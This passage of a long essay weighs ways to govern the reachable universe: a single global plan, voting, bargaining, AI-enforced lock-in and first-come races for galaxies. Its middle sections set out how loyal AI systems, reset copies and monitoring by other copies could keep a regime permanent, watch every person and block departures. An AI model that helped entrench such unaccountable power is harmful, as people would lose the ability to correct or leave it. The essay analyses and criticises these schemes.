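Another unit spent on herself adds 100/*x*, while another unit spent on the world always adds 1. She therefore spends the first 100 units on herself and the rest on the world. With 1,000 units she gives away 90%, and with a million she gives away 99.99%, although her concern for others has not changed. If most people are at all like this, even a mildly altruistic ruler would devote nearly the whole reachable universe to altruistic ends.

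But *y* could be anything she never tires of. For Earl it would be copies of himself. Other rulers might want shrines, or a larger work of art than anyone else has. Even if *y* is a moral cause, it may be a mistaken one. Forethought also notes that billionaires, with total wealth of about $16 trillion, give away around $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence against the argument. MacAskill reckons that giving could be 20–50% of what billionaires actually spend, since they reinvest most of their income, and reinvested money can still go to charity later.

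MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He later moved closer to 10%, and then settled on 5–10%, which he calls his "own best guess". The figure is one well-informed person's judgement rather than the output of a model, and it is not an estimate of how well a single ruler would do. MacAskill thinks a near-best future is most likely to come about if some people reach the right values and bargain with everyone else, which requires other people to hold resources too. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against treating a low percentage as bleak, because a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be wildly better than the world today.

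### A gamble on everything or a share for certain

Since no one can be sure which values are right, a plan is partly a bet on whose values will guide it. An invented example makes it possible to compare this bet with a division of resources. Suppose a fraction *p* of people hold a certain moral view. Under the plan, we pick one person at random, and that person's values decide what happens to everything. Under the division, each view receives resources in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Let *v*(*s*) be how good it is, by the lights of this view, to control a share *s* of all resources, with *v*(0) = 0 and *v*(1) = 1. Then

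$$\text{plan: } p \times v(1) + (1-p) \times v(0) = p, \qquad \text{division: } v(p).$$

If 4% of people hold the view, the expected values are as follows.

| How value grows with the share *s* | Plan | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: *v* = *s* | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Square root: *v* = √*s* | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Threshold: 1 if *s* is more than half, otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

With linear value, a 4% chance of getting everything is exactly as good as a certain 4% share. With square-root value, the first few galaxies matter most, so the division is five times as good as the gamble. People with such values would prefer the single plan only if their chance of controlling it were above 20%. Threshold values favor the single plan. Somebody might believe that the universe is worth something only if most of it serves one form of worship, which a single plan could achieve but a 4% share could not.

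A narrow target supports a single plan only if there is also a threshold, so that value appears only once most resources go to one use. On a linear view, a plan with a 4% chance of bringing about a mostly great future has the same expected value as a 4% share of resources, because that share still achieves 4% of the value. The share can never bring about a mostly great future by itself, but Moorhouse and MacAskill say that there is nothing magical about the 50% mark.

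The example also assumes that anything done with other people's resources is worth nothing, when some of it might be terrible. If resources are divided among people with many different views, someone will probably use their share to create misery. A person who would be dissatisfied with a future containing two bad star systems could therefore have a strong reason to prefer the gamble, which has some chance of preventing all of the misery. The example also ignores trade, which could make both shares more valuable, and threats, which could make them worse. It leaves out fighting over who gets to decide, and it assumes that a plan would stay in force once made.

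The random draw also has little to do with how people gain power. The winner of a real contest for control of everything would be unusually good at winning such contests, so the chance that the winner holds a decent view might be much lower than the share of the population that holds it.

A person may also be unsure which row of the table applies. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with a bold one. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, 5% of the best kind of future and 5% of extinction. The bold one gives a 70% chance of the best kind, 20% of extinction and 10% of a dystopia. They split their confidence equally among three moral views, one on which value is linear and two on which it has an upper limit. If the gap in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views, the cautious option wins easily and the bold one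 is worse than extinction. If the stakes are instead equalized by how widely values spread on each view, the two options come out nearly level. If the linear view has more at stake, as they think is plausible, the bold option wins clearly. So people who agree on all the probabilities, including how likely each moral view is, could still disagree about which option is better.

### A ruler, a majority or a bargain

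Picking a random dictator is the most extreme way to choose a global plan. Other procedures can also bind everyone, and they would produce very different plans from the same population.

A single ruler would leave most moral views unrepresented. If 1% of people hold the best view, a randomly chosen ruler has a 1% chance of holding it. A council of 100 randomly chosen people would have a 63% chance of including at least one person who held it, and a council of 1,000 would almost certainly include someone. Forethought also warns, without giving numbers, that concentrating power makes it less likely that anyone powerful holds the correct view. But if a council decided everything by majority vote, a lone member with the best view could lose every time.

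A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Suppose 96 people mildly dislike a new kind of experience and would each gain 1 from a ban. The other four think it is the best thing that has ever existed, and would each lose 1,000. The ban would pass by 96 votes to 4, even though the total losses would be more than 40 times the total gains. Forethought's real-world example is the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most voters have little interest in these drugs, while a minority values them highly, and Forethought thinks they are arguably not very harmful to society. If the minority had its own galaxies, it could do as it liked there, unless some common rule forbade it. But if the minority's favourite activity were cruelty, a ban would protect victims who have no vote.

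The voters' aims also matter. Forethought distinguishes procedures that give people what they want from procedures that combine their best guesses about what is right. The second kind could be very powerful under the right conditions. If 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of being right, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority is almost always wrong. The calculation also no longer holds if voters share biases, even when the average voter is fairly good, or if they mainly want to show which side they are on.

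The third way to reach a plan is to bargain. In a standard model, Nash bargaining, the two sides reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose two people divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first values every unit equally, and the second's satisfaction is the square root of what she receives. If she receives *x*, the product is √*x* × (100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is about 33. The first person gets the other 67 because the second is more easily satisfied.

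The outcome would change if they waited. Forethought points out that very rich people have met most of their easily satisfied wants, so they may value further resources linearly. If both had linear values, the same rule would split the units 50–50. Bargaining early therefore seems to favour whoever wants the distant galaxies for linear purposes, at least while other people still have more pressing wants. A stronger fallback would also change the split. For example, if one of two linear bargainers could take 20 units without a deal, that person's share would rise to 60.

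MacAskill gives another reason to reach some agreements early. Nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people might now accept a fair decision process that they would reject once they knew whom it favoured. This supports settling the procedure soon, but not deciding how each galaxy will be used.

### If reflection does converge

People who expect moral agreement have a good reply to the gamble. The calculation used the share of people who hold a view today, but a planner would have a very long time to think before acting. If having a good experience tends to make anyone believe that it is good, minds of many kinds might reach the same conclusions, however far apart they began. Rational people who respected one another's judgement might also agree in practice without sharing every intuition, by treating their own intuitions as one small piece of evidence among billions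 and acting on the combined view.

Forethought takes broad convergence seriously enough to think people should mostly act as if it will happen. If humans would converge, aliens and AI systems probably would too, because shared human preferences are too vague to pick out a narrow target by themselves. Forethought also thinks people can achieve more if convergence is real. Without it, a person with a billionth of all power who multiplied that power by a hundred might add about a millionth of what they would achieve with all of it. Forethought expects that a life spent helping humanity survive or reflect could add more than that if minds do converge.

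But convergence would help owners as well as planners. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of reaching the right view and acting on it. A single ruler would then have a 60% chance of using everything well. If everyone held an equal share instead, about 60% of all resources would almost certainly go to the best use. If value is linear in resources, the two arrangements have the same expected value. If value grows with the square root of resources, equal shares give an expected value of 0.77, compared with 0.6 under a single ruler. In the threshold case, equal shares give 1, because more than half of the resources serve the same purpose. If everybody converges or nobody does, the two arrangements do equally well in all three cases.

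Convergence alone is therefore no reason to prefer a plan. The planner would have to be more likely to reflect well than the average owner, which is possible. A planning body could choose its members for wisdom, and it could wait a long time before assigning any distant galaxies, since little would be lost by waiting. Ordinary owners might never question their values. But people who gain control over everything may do so by being ambitious and certain of themselves, so anyone who proposes a single plan needs to explain how the planner would be chosen and what would keep the planner open to changing course.

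## Could a plan be kept in force across space and time?

Even the wisest planner would need others to carry out the plan, and most of them would be too far away to supervise. The disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so sending a message from one edge to the other and getting a reply would take about 200,000 years. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. If a planner on Earth asked a colony there what it was doing, the answer would take about five million years to arrive, more than ten times as long as our species has existed.

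### Orders that arrive too late

Governments on Earth enforce most laws by punishing people who break them. *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, in Nautilus, asks what use a police force would be if it turned up three weeks after a robbery. If a colony 50,000 light years from the capital abandoned the plan and started building weapons, the news would take 50,000 years to reach the capital, and a fleet travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take slightly longer to reach the colony. By then, the rebels would have had over 100,000 years to prepare. Forethought adds that punishing an aggressor is burdensome, so each neighbouring galaxy would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

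The expansion of space makes the problem worse. Most galaxies will eventually lose contact with one another for good, and after that no new instructions can pass between them. A plan for the whole reachable universe therefore requires each ship to carry the goal, agents who will keep pursuing it, and some means of stopping colonists who would rather do something else. Human garrisons would be poor enforcers. If a garrison 50,000 light years from home sent back a question, the answer would arrive some 4,000 generations later.

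### How machines might keep to a goal

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that if people had artificial general intelligence (AGI), they could build institutions that pursued almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

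This would be a case of lock-in, the paper's term for when most of the ways an important feature of the future could have turned out stop being realistic possibilities. Human extinction is one example. Letting everyone go their own way can be another, if independent groups scramble to leave in different directions and make global coordination permanently impossible.

Preserving the goal is the simplest part of keeping a plan in force. We can still read the Bible, but we cannot ask the people who wrote it about dilemmas created by later technology. A stored mind could answer such questions about a plan. It might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the plan's founders.

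Copies would protect the stored mind from damage. Suppose a ship keeps three copies, and each has an independent chance $p$ of getting a particular binary digit wrong. If the ship always goes with the majority, the digit comes out wrong only when at least two copies fail, which has a probability of

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With seven copies, it is wrong less than once in ten billion. Engineers have codes that achieve the same reliability with much less duplication. If the copies are also far apart, no local accident can destroy them all.

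But an AI's values can change even if its data is copied perfectly. An AI that manages a galaxy has to learn about it, and what it learns might alter its values, as happens with people. Forethought's lock-in paper suggests keeping an untouched copy of the original mind and starting it afresh for each hard decision. The copy would need to learn only the facts of the case, and would have had no other experiences that could change it. Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders, and disagreement between them would suggest that the order was influencing the answer. The institution could also frequently reset the AI systems that do the everyday work, test them in simulated crises, and have less experienced copies monitor them.

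If individual systems drift at random, the institution can outvote the ones that have drifted, but voting does not help when the same argument misleads every copy. The paper notes that a cautious institution could then refuse to consider the argument, and that an extreme one could halt philosophy or even all technological progress.

The institution must also deal with anyone who does not share its goal. The paper assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so the argument is about keeping power rather than winning it. Earlier regimes relied on soldiers and officials who could change sides. If loyal AI systems did every essential job, a strike or mutiny by humans would no longer threaten the regime. It could assign an AI to watch each person, though the paper suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough. The regime might need to watch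 only for weapons of mass destruction, rival powers, and ships leaving without permission.

Past attempts at permanence have a poor record. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The paper argues that the usual causes of collapse would be weak or absent under a world government run by machines that do not age. Such a government would have no foreign invaders or dying leaders, and once technology stopped advancing, new inventions would no longer favour new values. This is a fair reply to simple extrapolation from history, but it does not rule out new causes of collapse. The paper's most confident claim is that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate would have little left to learn. It also argues that trillion-year stability is more likely than not to be feasible, if no aliens interfere.

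### What could still go wrong

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since filled in much of the detail, but nobody can run a test of whether an institution would last a million years.

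In an interview for Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says it is not at all obvious that anyone could make commitments this durable. They would have to hold while the world kept changing, and people might make them long before technology had reached its limits. An expansion launched too early could have no defense against weapons invented later. Forethought's nightwatchman essay therefore suggests it may be better to delay expansion until technology is nearly mature. Even a delay of a million years would put very few galaxies out of reach.

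Enforcers could be extremely reliable and still fail somewhere. If each of 20 billion galaxies had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of breaking away, we should expect about 20 to do so. To have a 99% chance that none did, the risk in each galaxy would have to be about one in two trillion. Losing 20 galaxies would hardly matter if the others could easily defend themselves. But a single breakaway galaxy could ruin the whole plan if it could conquer its neighbours or start a physical chain reaction that destroyed everything in its path.

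The failures might not be independent, either. Forethought warns that identical enforcers would share the same bugs, while using many different designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every galaxy uses the same design, enforcement has a 1% chance of failing everywhere. If 100 designs each cover 1% of the galaxies, the chance that at least one is flawed is 63%. As long as each failure stays local, the expected loss is the same either way, and variety avoids risking everything on one design. But if a single rogue galaxy can destroy all the others, using many designs raises the risk of total disaster from 1% to 63%. So nobody can say how varied the enforcers should be without knowing more about physics and war in space.

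Competition could also restart inside the authority and change what it pursues without anyone deciding that it should. Two branches, both loyal to the plan, might manage neighbouring star systems, with one slightly more inclined to see its own growth as a service to the plan. That branch asks for more ships and gets them, and when the authority founds new branches, it copies the larger one a little more often. If that advantage is 1% per round, the ratio of this type of branch to the other grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 rounds.

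Carlsmith says the most pessimistic people expect this kind of selection wherever there is variation. They think stopping all of it would take "fractal totalitarianism", or control at every scale. He adds that a government may only need to stop a few kinds of competition, as governments do in today's economy. In my example, regular checks by an unchanged original mind might catch the slow shift from service towards growth, but only if the authority did not also select inspectors for approving growth.

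### If enforcement worked too well

Even if engineers could solve all of these problems, we might not want them to. Writing on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether the quick collapse of past totalitarian regimes had been luck. He thought such a regime could last only if it reliably produced successors who believed in it. But while freer countries exist, he argued, it must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger was movement towards world government. A global plan enforced by ageless AIs would combine both dangers.

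Forethought's lock-in paper mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, then unpublished, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. That is some evidence against Caplan's emphasis on succession. However, those dictators also faced coups and foreign enemies, which an AI-run world government might not. Without those threats, a ruler who never aged could stay in power for much more than four extra years.

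People who disliked the plan would also have nowhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. In space, this would be deliberate, because the enforcers must prevent unauthorised departures. The political scientist Daniel Deudney fears that expansion into space would itself lead to totalitarian government, on Earth and beyond. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* takes the danger seriously but argues that it can be reduced.

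A lasting government might also get steadily worse at its job. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares governments with large pieces of software. As programmers add features, the parts come to depend on one another and each change becomes harder than the last, until someone rewrites the program from scratch. Laws grow tangled in a similar way. Old firms are no more likely to die than young ones, but they tend to grow more slowly, while industries with many different firms seem to keep innovating. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would be more like a single firm or a whole industry.

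Error correction would not stop this kind of decay, because it would preserve every bad amendment along with the good ones. Hanson also points out, in another post on Overcoming Bias, that a world government with no outside threats could more easily keep itself going even if it did harm. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on the same blog, he says he had missed the most worrying scenario, a world government that is good at pursuing bad values.

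### The temptation to stay at home

Hanson expects a strong central authority to be tempted to stop people from settling other stars at all. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people might want a world government for reasons such as restraining economic competition, limiting population growth or stopping their descendants' values from drifting. An independent colony could undo any of these by letting its population explode, changing its values and then outcompeting industries back home. The authority could not approve every distant decision without long delays, and including distant colonists in government as equals would slow everything down. Even if the authority controlled everyone else, one group that escaped and kept expanding could undo that success. Independent colonies would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

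In *Our Likely Future Filter*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes four long-run outcomes. Relatively free expeditions may leave and settle the galaxy. A catastrophe may permanently end civilisation on Earth. Expeditions may leave under permanent control from Earth, which he considers unlikely because such control seems so hard to achieve. Finally, an entrenched world government may prevent expeditions from leaving, which he sees as the biggest remaining obstacle to settling the stars.

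Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman disagree with Hanson about the controlled expeditions. They think that each expedition could keep its values stable, and that colonies which later met could settle their differences by a procedure fixed before they left. If they are right, a plan could cover the galaxies, and a planner would not need to ban expansion because it could send its own expeditions and rely on them to keep to the plan. If Hanson is right, a planner who cared most about control would keep everyone at home and, on linear values, lose nearly all the value available in the reachable universe.

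A temporary ban would sacrifice much less than a permanent one, but somebody would have to lift it, and the people who could might be those whose status depended on keeping a single centre of power.

### What a plan loses by shutting out rivals

Carlsmith worries that even a government with humane aims could stagnate. If it shut down competition, the existing order would no longer face pressure to improve, and nobody could hold it to account. He thinks that our morality is incoherent and that we fail badly even by its standards, so he does not want to lock in today's culture, or even today's human biology. People have also learned much of what they know through competition from below, so a civilisation that banned it might never discover what it was missing.

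If every galaxy followed the same design, nobody could look at another galaxy and see that a different way of life was better. In Caplan's account, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Under a uniform plan, a mistake in the original design could be repeated 20 billion times with nothing to compare it to.

Carlsmith thinks that good futures may need substantial limits on competition, because it could favour groups that lie, exploit their workers or value growth for its own sake. But he is disturbed by how severe some of those limits might have to be. He ends up somewhere between free competition and severe limits, and does not specify which kinds of competition to forbid. One plausible rule is to stop people from conquering others or destroying shared resources, and to let societies compete for members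 and ideas. An authority would still have to decide whether very effective propaganda was a permitted form of competition or an attack.

### A plan that can change its mind

A defender of the plan can reply that it need not fix how people live. It could set aside galaxies for different kinds of society, protect them from conquest, and let everyone learn from the results. Forethought's lock-in paper suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The founders could also make the institution stable for only a few decades at first, and extend that period as they became surer of what they wanted.

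Allowing the rules to change is the best answer to the charge of stagnation, but it would make the enforcers' job much harder. Under Forethought's nightwatchman proposal, the enforcers would change their rules when everyone voted for a new prohibition. If officials counted the votes at the centre of the Milky Way, ballots from the edge would take about 50,000 years to arrive, and the result would take as long to return. The voters might have changed their minds long before then. Regions would also live under different versions of the law while the news spread, so the enforcers would need rules for disputes between them.

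If an enforcer accepts amendments, rebels can also attack it by forging one, which may be much easier than defeating it by force. Forethought recognises that rogue actors can rewrite the rules if they are too easy to change, but that rules that are too hard to change may block moral progress. A cryptographic signature could show that a message came from the right office, but not that the vote was fair or that nobody had manipulated the voters.

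The safeguards against drift can also block moral progress. Suppose the founders had lived in 1700 and left a copy of one of their minds to check later decisions. That mind might have rejected the abolition of slavery as a corruption of their values. A check strict enough to catch every unwanted change will also catch some that the founders would have welcomed if they had gone through the same reflection. To allow such progress, the enforcers must sometimes accept conclusions that the original mind would reject, and must somehow distinguish them from the conclusions of a mind that has gone wrong.

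The enforcers would also have to leave most of their power unused. A machine that can stop any colony from building a doomsday weapon can probably also stop it from holding an election. Forethought wants enforcement to cover only a narrow code, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the machines would keep to that code. It also suggests that the machines could switch themselves off once the galaxies had lost contact with one another, since a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. After that, nobody would be left to stop cruelty inside a galaxy. By Ord's estimate of when the galaxies will lose contact, the machines would by then have held power for about 150 billion years.

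## What happens if resources go to whoever arrives first?

Under open access, there would be no plan for the distant galaxies and no property rights in them, so each would go to whoever landed there first. The best-known argument that this would end badly is in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Partly to explain why we see no aliens, Hanson asked what a region of space would look like long after a wave of settlers had passed through it.

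### Why the frontier goes to the fastest

Hanson's settlers spread between "oases", which are stars or other places rich in resources. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and sends out more seeds. The first seed to arrive gets the oasis, because Hanson finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty oasis when seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The settlers differ in what they want, are free to act on it, and have descendants who tend to resemble them. Technology has stopped improving, so nobody can catch up later with a better engine.

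Each colony has to choose how long to grow and how far to send its seeds. On average, the number of its seeds that survive to reach new oases is

$$G = \frac{R(T - x/v)}{C \times A}.$$

Here $x$ is the distance a seed flies, $v$ is its speed, and $T$ is the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes $x/v$, so the colony has $T - x/v$ to grow before it launches. $R$ is the amount of resources it has gathered by then, minus what it used for the launch site. $C$ is the amount needed for one more seed, so the colony launches $R/C$ seeds. $A$ is the number of seeds that must leave for one to survive the flight, on average. $A$ rises with distance, and builders can lower it by making tougher seeds, which raises $C$.

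At the very front every oasis is still empty, so settlers stay there only by keeping up the highest average speed, $x/T$, with stops included. But they can't go so fast that their line dies out. Their rule is therefore

$$\text{maximise } \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to } G \geq 1.$$

Suppose a colony grows for 100 years and then launches 1,024 seeds at half the speed of light, and accidents destroy half of the remaining seeds in every 10 light years. If the seeds fly 90 light years, two survive on average, and the average speed, including the time spent growing, is 0.321 of the speed of light. If they fly 100 light years, one survives on average, and the average speed is 0.333. Settlers who choose 90 light years double their colonies every generation, but after a million years they are about 12,000 light years behind those who choose 100 and only replace theirs. Settlers who tried 110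 light years would go faster still, but would average half a survivor per colony and die out.

This is why only one seed per oasis survives at the frontier. If two survived, settlers could give up one of them for a little more speed. Sooner or later some would, and their descendants would become the new frontier. Nobody has to plan or want this. The conservationist might stop to protect a living planet and be content with her choice, but somebody else would reach the next empty oasis first.

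The other 1,023 seeds, with everything that went into them, are lost between the stars. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His settlers use whatever helps them grow quickly. They may ignore most of a star's light, because the structures needed to collect it would take too long to return what went into building them. Settlers who fall behind try to get back to the front rather than stay and use what remains, at least if they keep their ancestors' preferences.

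### When it becomes too late to coordinate

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson asked how much coordination it would take to prevent such a race. At one extreme, a strong central government ensures for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality and work to keep their neighbours and descendants the same. If that personality favours slow expansion, the colonists expand slowly. At the other extreme, settlers compete much as plants and animals do, and the fastest take the frontier. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

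The opportunity to coordinate is temporary. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who left without permission. Overrunning them gets harder as growth slows. Once enough varied groups are far enough away and moving fast enough, threats and rewards from home can't reach them in time to affect what they do.

This is in tension with Forethought's suggestion of delaying expansion until technology is nearly mature. Waiting would make the enforcers more reliable, but if Hanson is right, the centre would also lose its advantage over anyone who slips away. The rules and some way of controlling launches would need to be in place before that happened.

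Competition might itself lead some colonists to cooperate. Hanson describes groups of colonists who agree not to aim at the same oasis and who keep outsiders away from their stretch of the frontier. An intense race could favour such groups because they waste fewer seeds on oases that are already occupied.

Hanson also changed his view of what the race leaves behind. Racers give up very little by leaving a few colonists at an oasis, so selection works only weakly against it. Those colonists could eventually fill the whole region and hold it, because Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering one. A region that looked dead might therefore become "lively and full". But even if the race burned very little, the region would belong to whichever colonists the racers had happened to leave there, and Hanson thinks their aims could be somewhat arbitrary.

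### A race for a prize worth 100

Racing can be wasteful even without seeds or selection. Suppose two groups compete for a galaxy worth 100 to each of them. Whichever spends more gets there first, and neither gets its spending back. If both planned to spend 40, either could win outright by spending 41, so neither can settle on a fixed amount. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Against such a rival, a group that spends $s$ wins with probability $s/100$, so its expected gain is

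$$\frac{s}{100} \times 100 - s = 0$$

whatever $s$ is. Each group spends 50 on average, so together they use up the entire value of the galaxy. In any particular race they might spend almost nothing, or nearly 200.

Less is lost if luck plays a part. If each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, two groups spend 25 each and half the prize survives. With ten such groups, only a tenth survives. The waste also shrinks when the groups are unequal. If everyone knows that one of two groups can't spend more than 20, the other can be sure of winning by spending slightly more.

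Suppose one group already has a title to the galaxy, and both groups know that someone will enforce it. Neither gains by racing, so all 100 is left. Even tossing a coin for the title would leave each group with an expected 50 instead of nothing.

The waste thus comes from open access rather than from secure property. Hanson's settlers generally keep an oasis once they have landed, which makes arriving first more valuable and the race fiercer. But they have no way to own a place that nobody has reached yet.

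The settlement of the American West may have gone wrong in a similar way. In *Property Rights in Space*, the economist David Friedman mentions an argument that the homestead laws destroyed much of the land's value, because people moved there to claim free land before it was worth farming. He has reservations about the argument. If it is right, the loss came from how people had to acquire the land, since their ownership was secure once they had it.

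### How much would a race burn?

Neither of Hanson's papers estimates what fraction of all resources a race would use up. The wildfire image suggests a large fraction, but the model also allows a tiny one. If a colony spent a thousand years of a Sun-like star's output on launching seeds, it would use about one ten-millionth of what the star emits in ten billion years. The loss would be far larger if settlers could quickly convert matter into energy.

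Going faster also soon stops being worthwhile. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy. If we ignore the expansion of space, the extra speed saves about nine million years on a journey of a billion light years. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves less than a million years.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, adds that dust and radiation would destroy probes that flew too fast. Even without those limits, he finds that reaching high speeds would use up only a small part of the resources settlers could reach. Giving probes a hundred million times as much energy would require harvesting a region with that many times the volume, but only about 464 times the width.

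Sending more probes could use up much more of the resources, in principle any amount. If all the rivals already fly at the highest practical speed, a group can still improve its chances by launching extra probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. This competition resembles the version of the race for 100 in which luck plays a part and half or more of the prize is lost.

Sandberg also considers two groups that start from the same place with different resources. If each can see the other's actions, the richer one can send a faster probe to every target and take everything. The weaker group's best hope may be to launch early and in secret, or to gamble on risky probes. But launching first is not always an advantage. In one of his examples, a group heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A rival that starts out slower stops nearby to gather resources,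 uses them to build faster probes, and arrives after 214 years.

Hanson's argument about selection also needs many generations. With hops of 100 light years, crossing the Milky Way would take about a thousand generations. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, think settlers could skip nearly all of them. They imagine taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors, then firing self-copying probes directly at every galaxy within reach. By their count, probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light could reach 762 million bright galaxies. Sending two probes with 30-gram payloads to each would use about six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-tonne payloads, it would use 11,400 years of output, which is still a short time on a cosmic scale.

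Each probe would then build a launch site in its new galaxy and send copies to the other stars there. The most distant colony might be as few as two steps from home. The 1% advantage that grew enormously over a thousand rounds inside a single authority would come to only about 2% over two steps. Because the reachable universe is finite, the settlers eventually run out of empty oases, after which speed gives them no advantage.

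Armstrong and Sandberg say their most vulnerable assumptions concern dust between the galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets. If there were ten times as much coarse dust, it would be difficult to reach anything beyond our Local Group. If there isn't that much, direct launches are a serious problem for Hanson's claim that selection would shape the settlers' values.

People could race for resources without any evolution if some groups already want to be first when they leave home. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that some people would want to spread their values and others to escape from a dominant group. The dominant group might then send "police probes" everywhere to stop them. Even if several civilisations were all happy to leave the universe empty, each could still grab it for fear that another would.

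Landing first might not secure a whole galaxy either. In a galaxy as large as the Milky Way, a probe that landed at one star would need tens of thousands of years to reach the rest. A rival that arrived 10,000 years later, but had aimed probes at thousands of stars, could still take most of the galaxy. This gives both sides another reason to send more probes.

A race for speed alone therefore looks less wasteful than the title of Hanson's paper suggests, but a contest of numbers or weapons could still use up a great deal. Sandberg also doubts that settlement must waste significant resources, but he warns of major waste if people lose contact before they agree on good ground rules. According to earlier work he cites, energy will be much more useful in the far future, so using it too early could reduce its usefulness by a factor of 10³⁰. Rivals who don't trust one another to wait might use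 it early anyway.

### Assigning titles before anyone leaves

Direct launches do make a race easier to prevent. If nearly all the first probes leave from one solar system, people there can settle who owns what before the probes go. The lawyer David Collins (2008), in *Efficient Allocation of Real Property Rights on the Planet Mars*, compares several ways of doing this for a single planet.

The oldest rule is *first possession*, under which whoever occupies land first owns it. It rewards people for taking risks, but Collins worries that they would spend too much on arriving early, and that the first to arrive might not be the best at using the land. He prefers to limit each claim, perhaps to everything within 100 kilometres of the landing site, with more for a lander that made good use of a larger area. Mars has the area of about 4,600 such plots, so arriving second would still be worthwhile.

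Collins says a limit on each landing would avoid inefficient races, but he admits that some plots are better than others and people would still race for the best ones. The limit would also do little to restrain a group that can make billions of landings. For galaxies, the limit would have to apply to each owner. Somebody would then have to decide who counts as an owner, including whether each copy could claim its own star if Earl made a million copies of himself.

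An *auction* held in advance removes the reason to race, because the winner owns the site even if someone else could get there first. Collins objects that an auction would be complicated to run and as inefficient as a race, since the winner would have to spend money compensating the losers instead of on the expedition. But if the winner pays 70, somebody else can spend that 70, whereas 70 burned as fuel is gone.

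A better objection is that an auction favours people who are rich or who understand what is for sale. Collins expects most countries would give up their uncertain claims to Mars for a small guaranteed payment, and he mentions the story that Manhattan was sold for $24. He means this as encouragement, but people who sold their claims to galaxies for a little cash might later see the story as a warning.

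*Equal shares* would also remove the race, and would not favour the rich. Collins thinks nobody would pay for a mission to Mars if people who had contributed nothing got an equal share of the rewards. That worry is fair for a project he says might cost $55 billion, but weaker for galaxies if Armstrong and Sandberg are right about how cheap the launches could be. Someone with two galaxies could offer one to whoever carried her settlers to the other. Friedman also points out that land, unlike a book, already exists, so we don't need ownership to get someone to produce it.

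It is harder to decide who receives a share. If every new person gets one, anyone who can easily copy minds has a reason to make as many copies as possible. People would then race to create claimants instead of to reach stars. A cut-off date would prevent this, but it would exclude everyone born later, including nearly everyone who will ever live in the galaxies being allocated. Later generations might do better if property titles expired or were taxed.

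A title assigned in advance also needs more protection than a settlement that already exists. Friedman describes "natural property", which owners can defend for themselves, as a mining colony on an asteroid can by hiding behind rock or throwing it at intruders. But if a thief lands in the conservationist's galaxy before she does, the thief has this advantage. Friedman also thinks people can protect property by committing themselves to fight for it even when they would lose more by fighting than the property is worth, as Britain did in the Falklands. This works only if everyone recognises roughly the same claims, so a public register of titles would help. Somebody might still have to inspect the ships before they left.

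### What the Outer Space Treaty says

Existing law bars governments from making the first division by claiming galaxies and selling off parts of them. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

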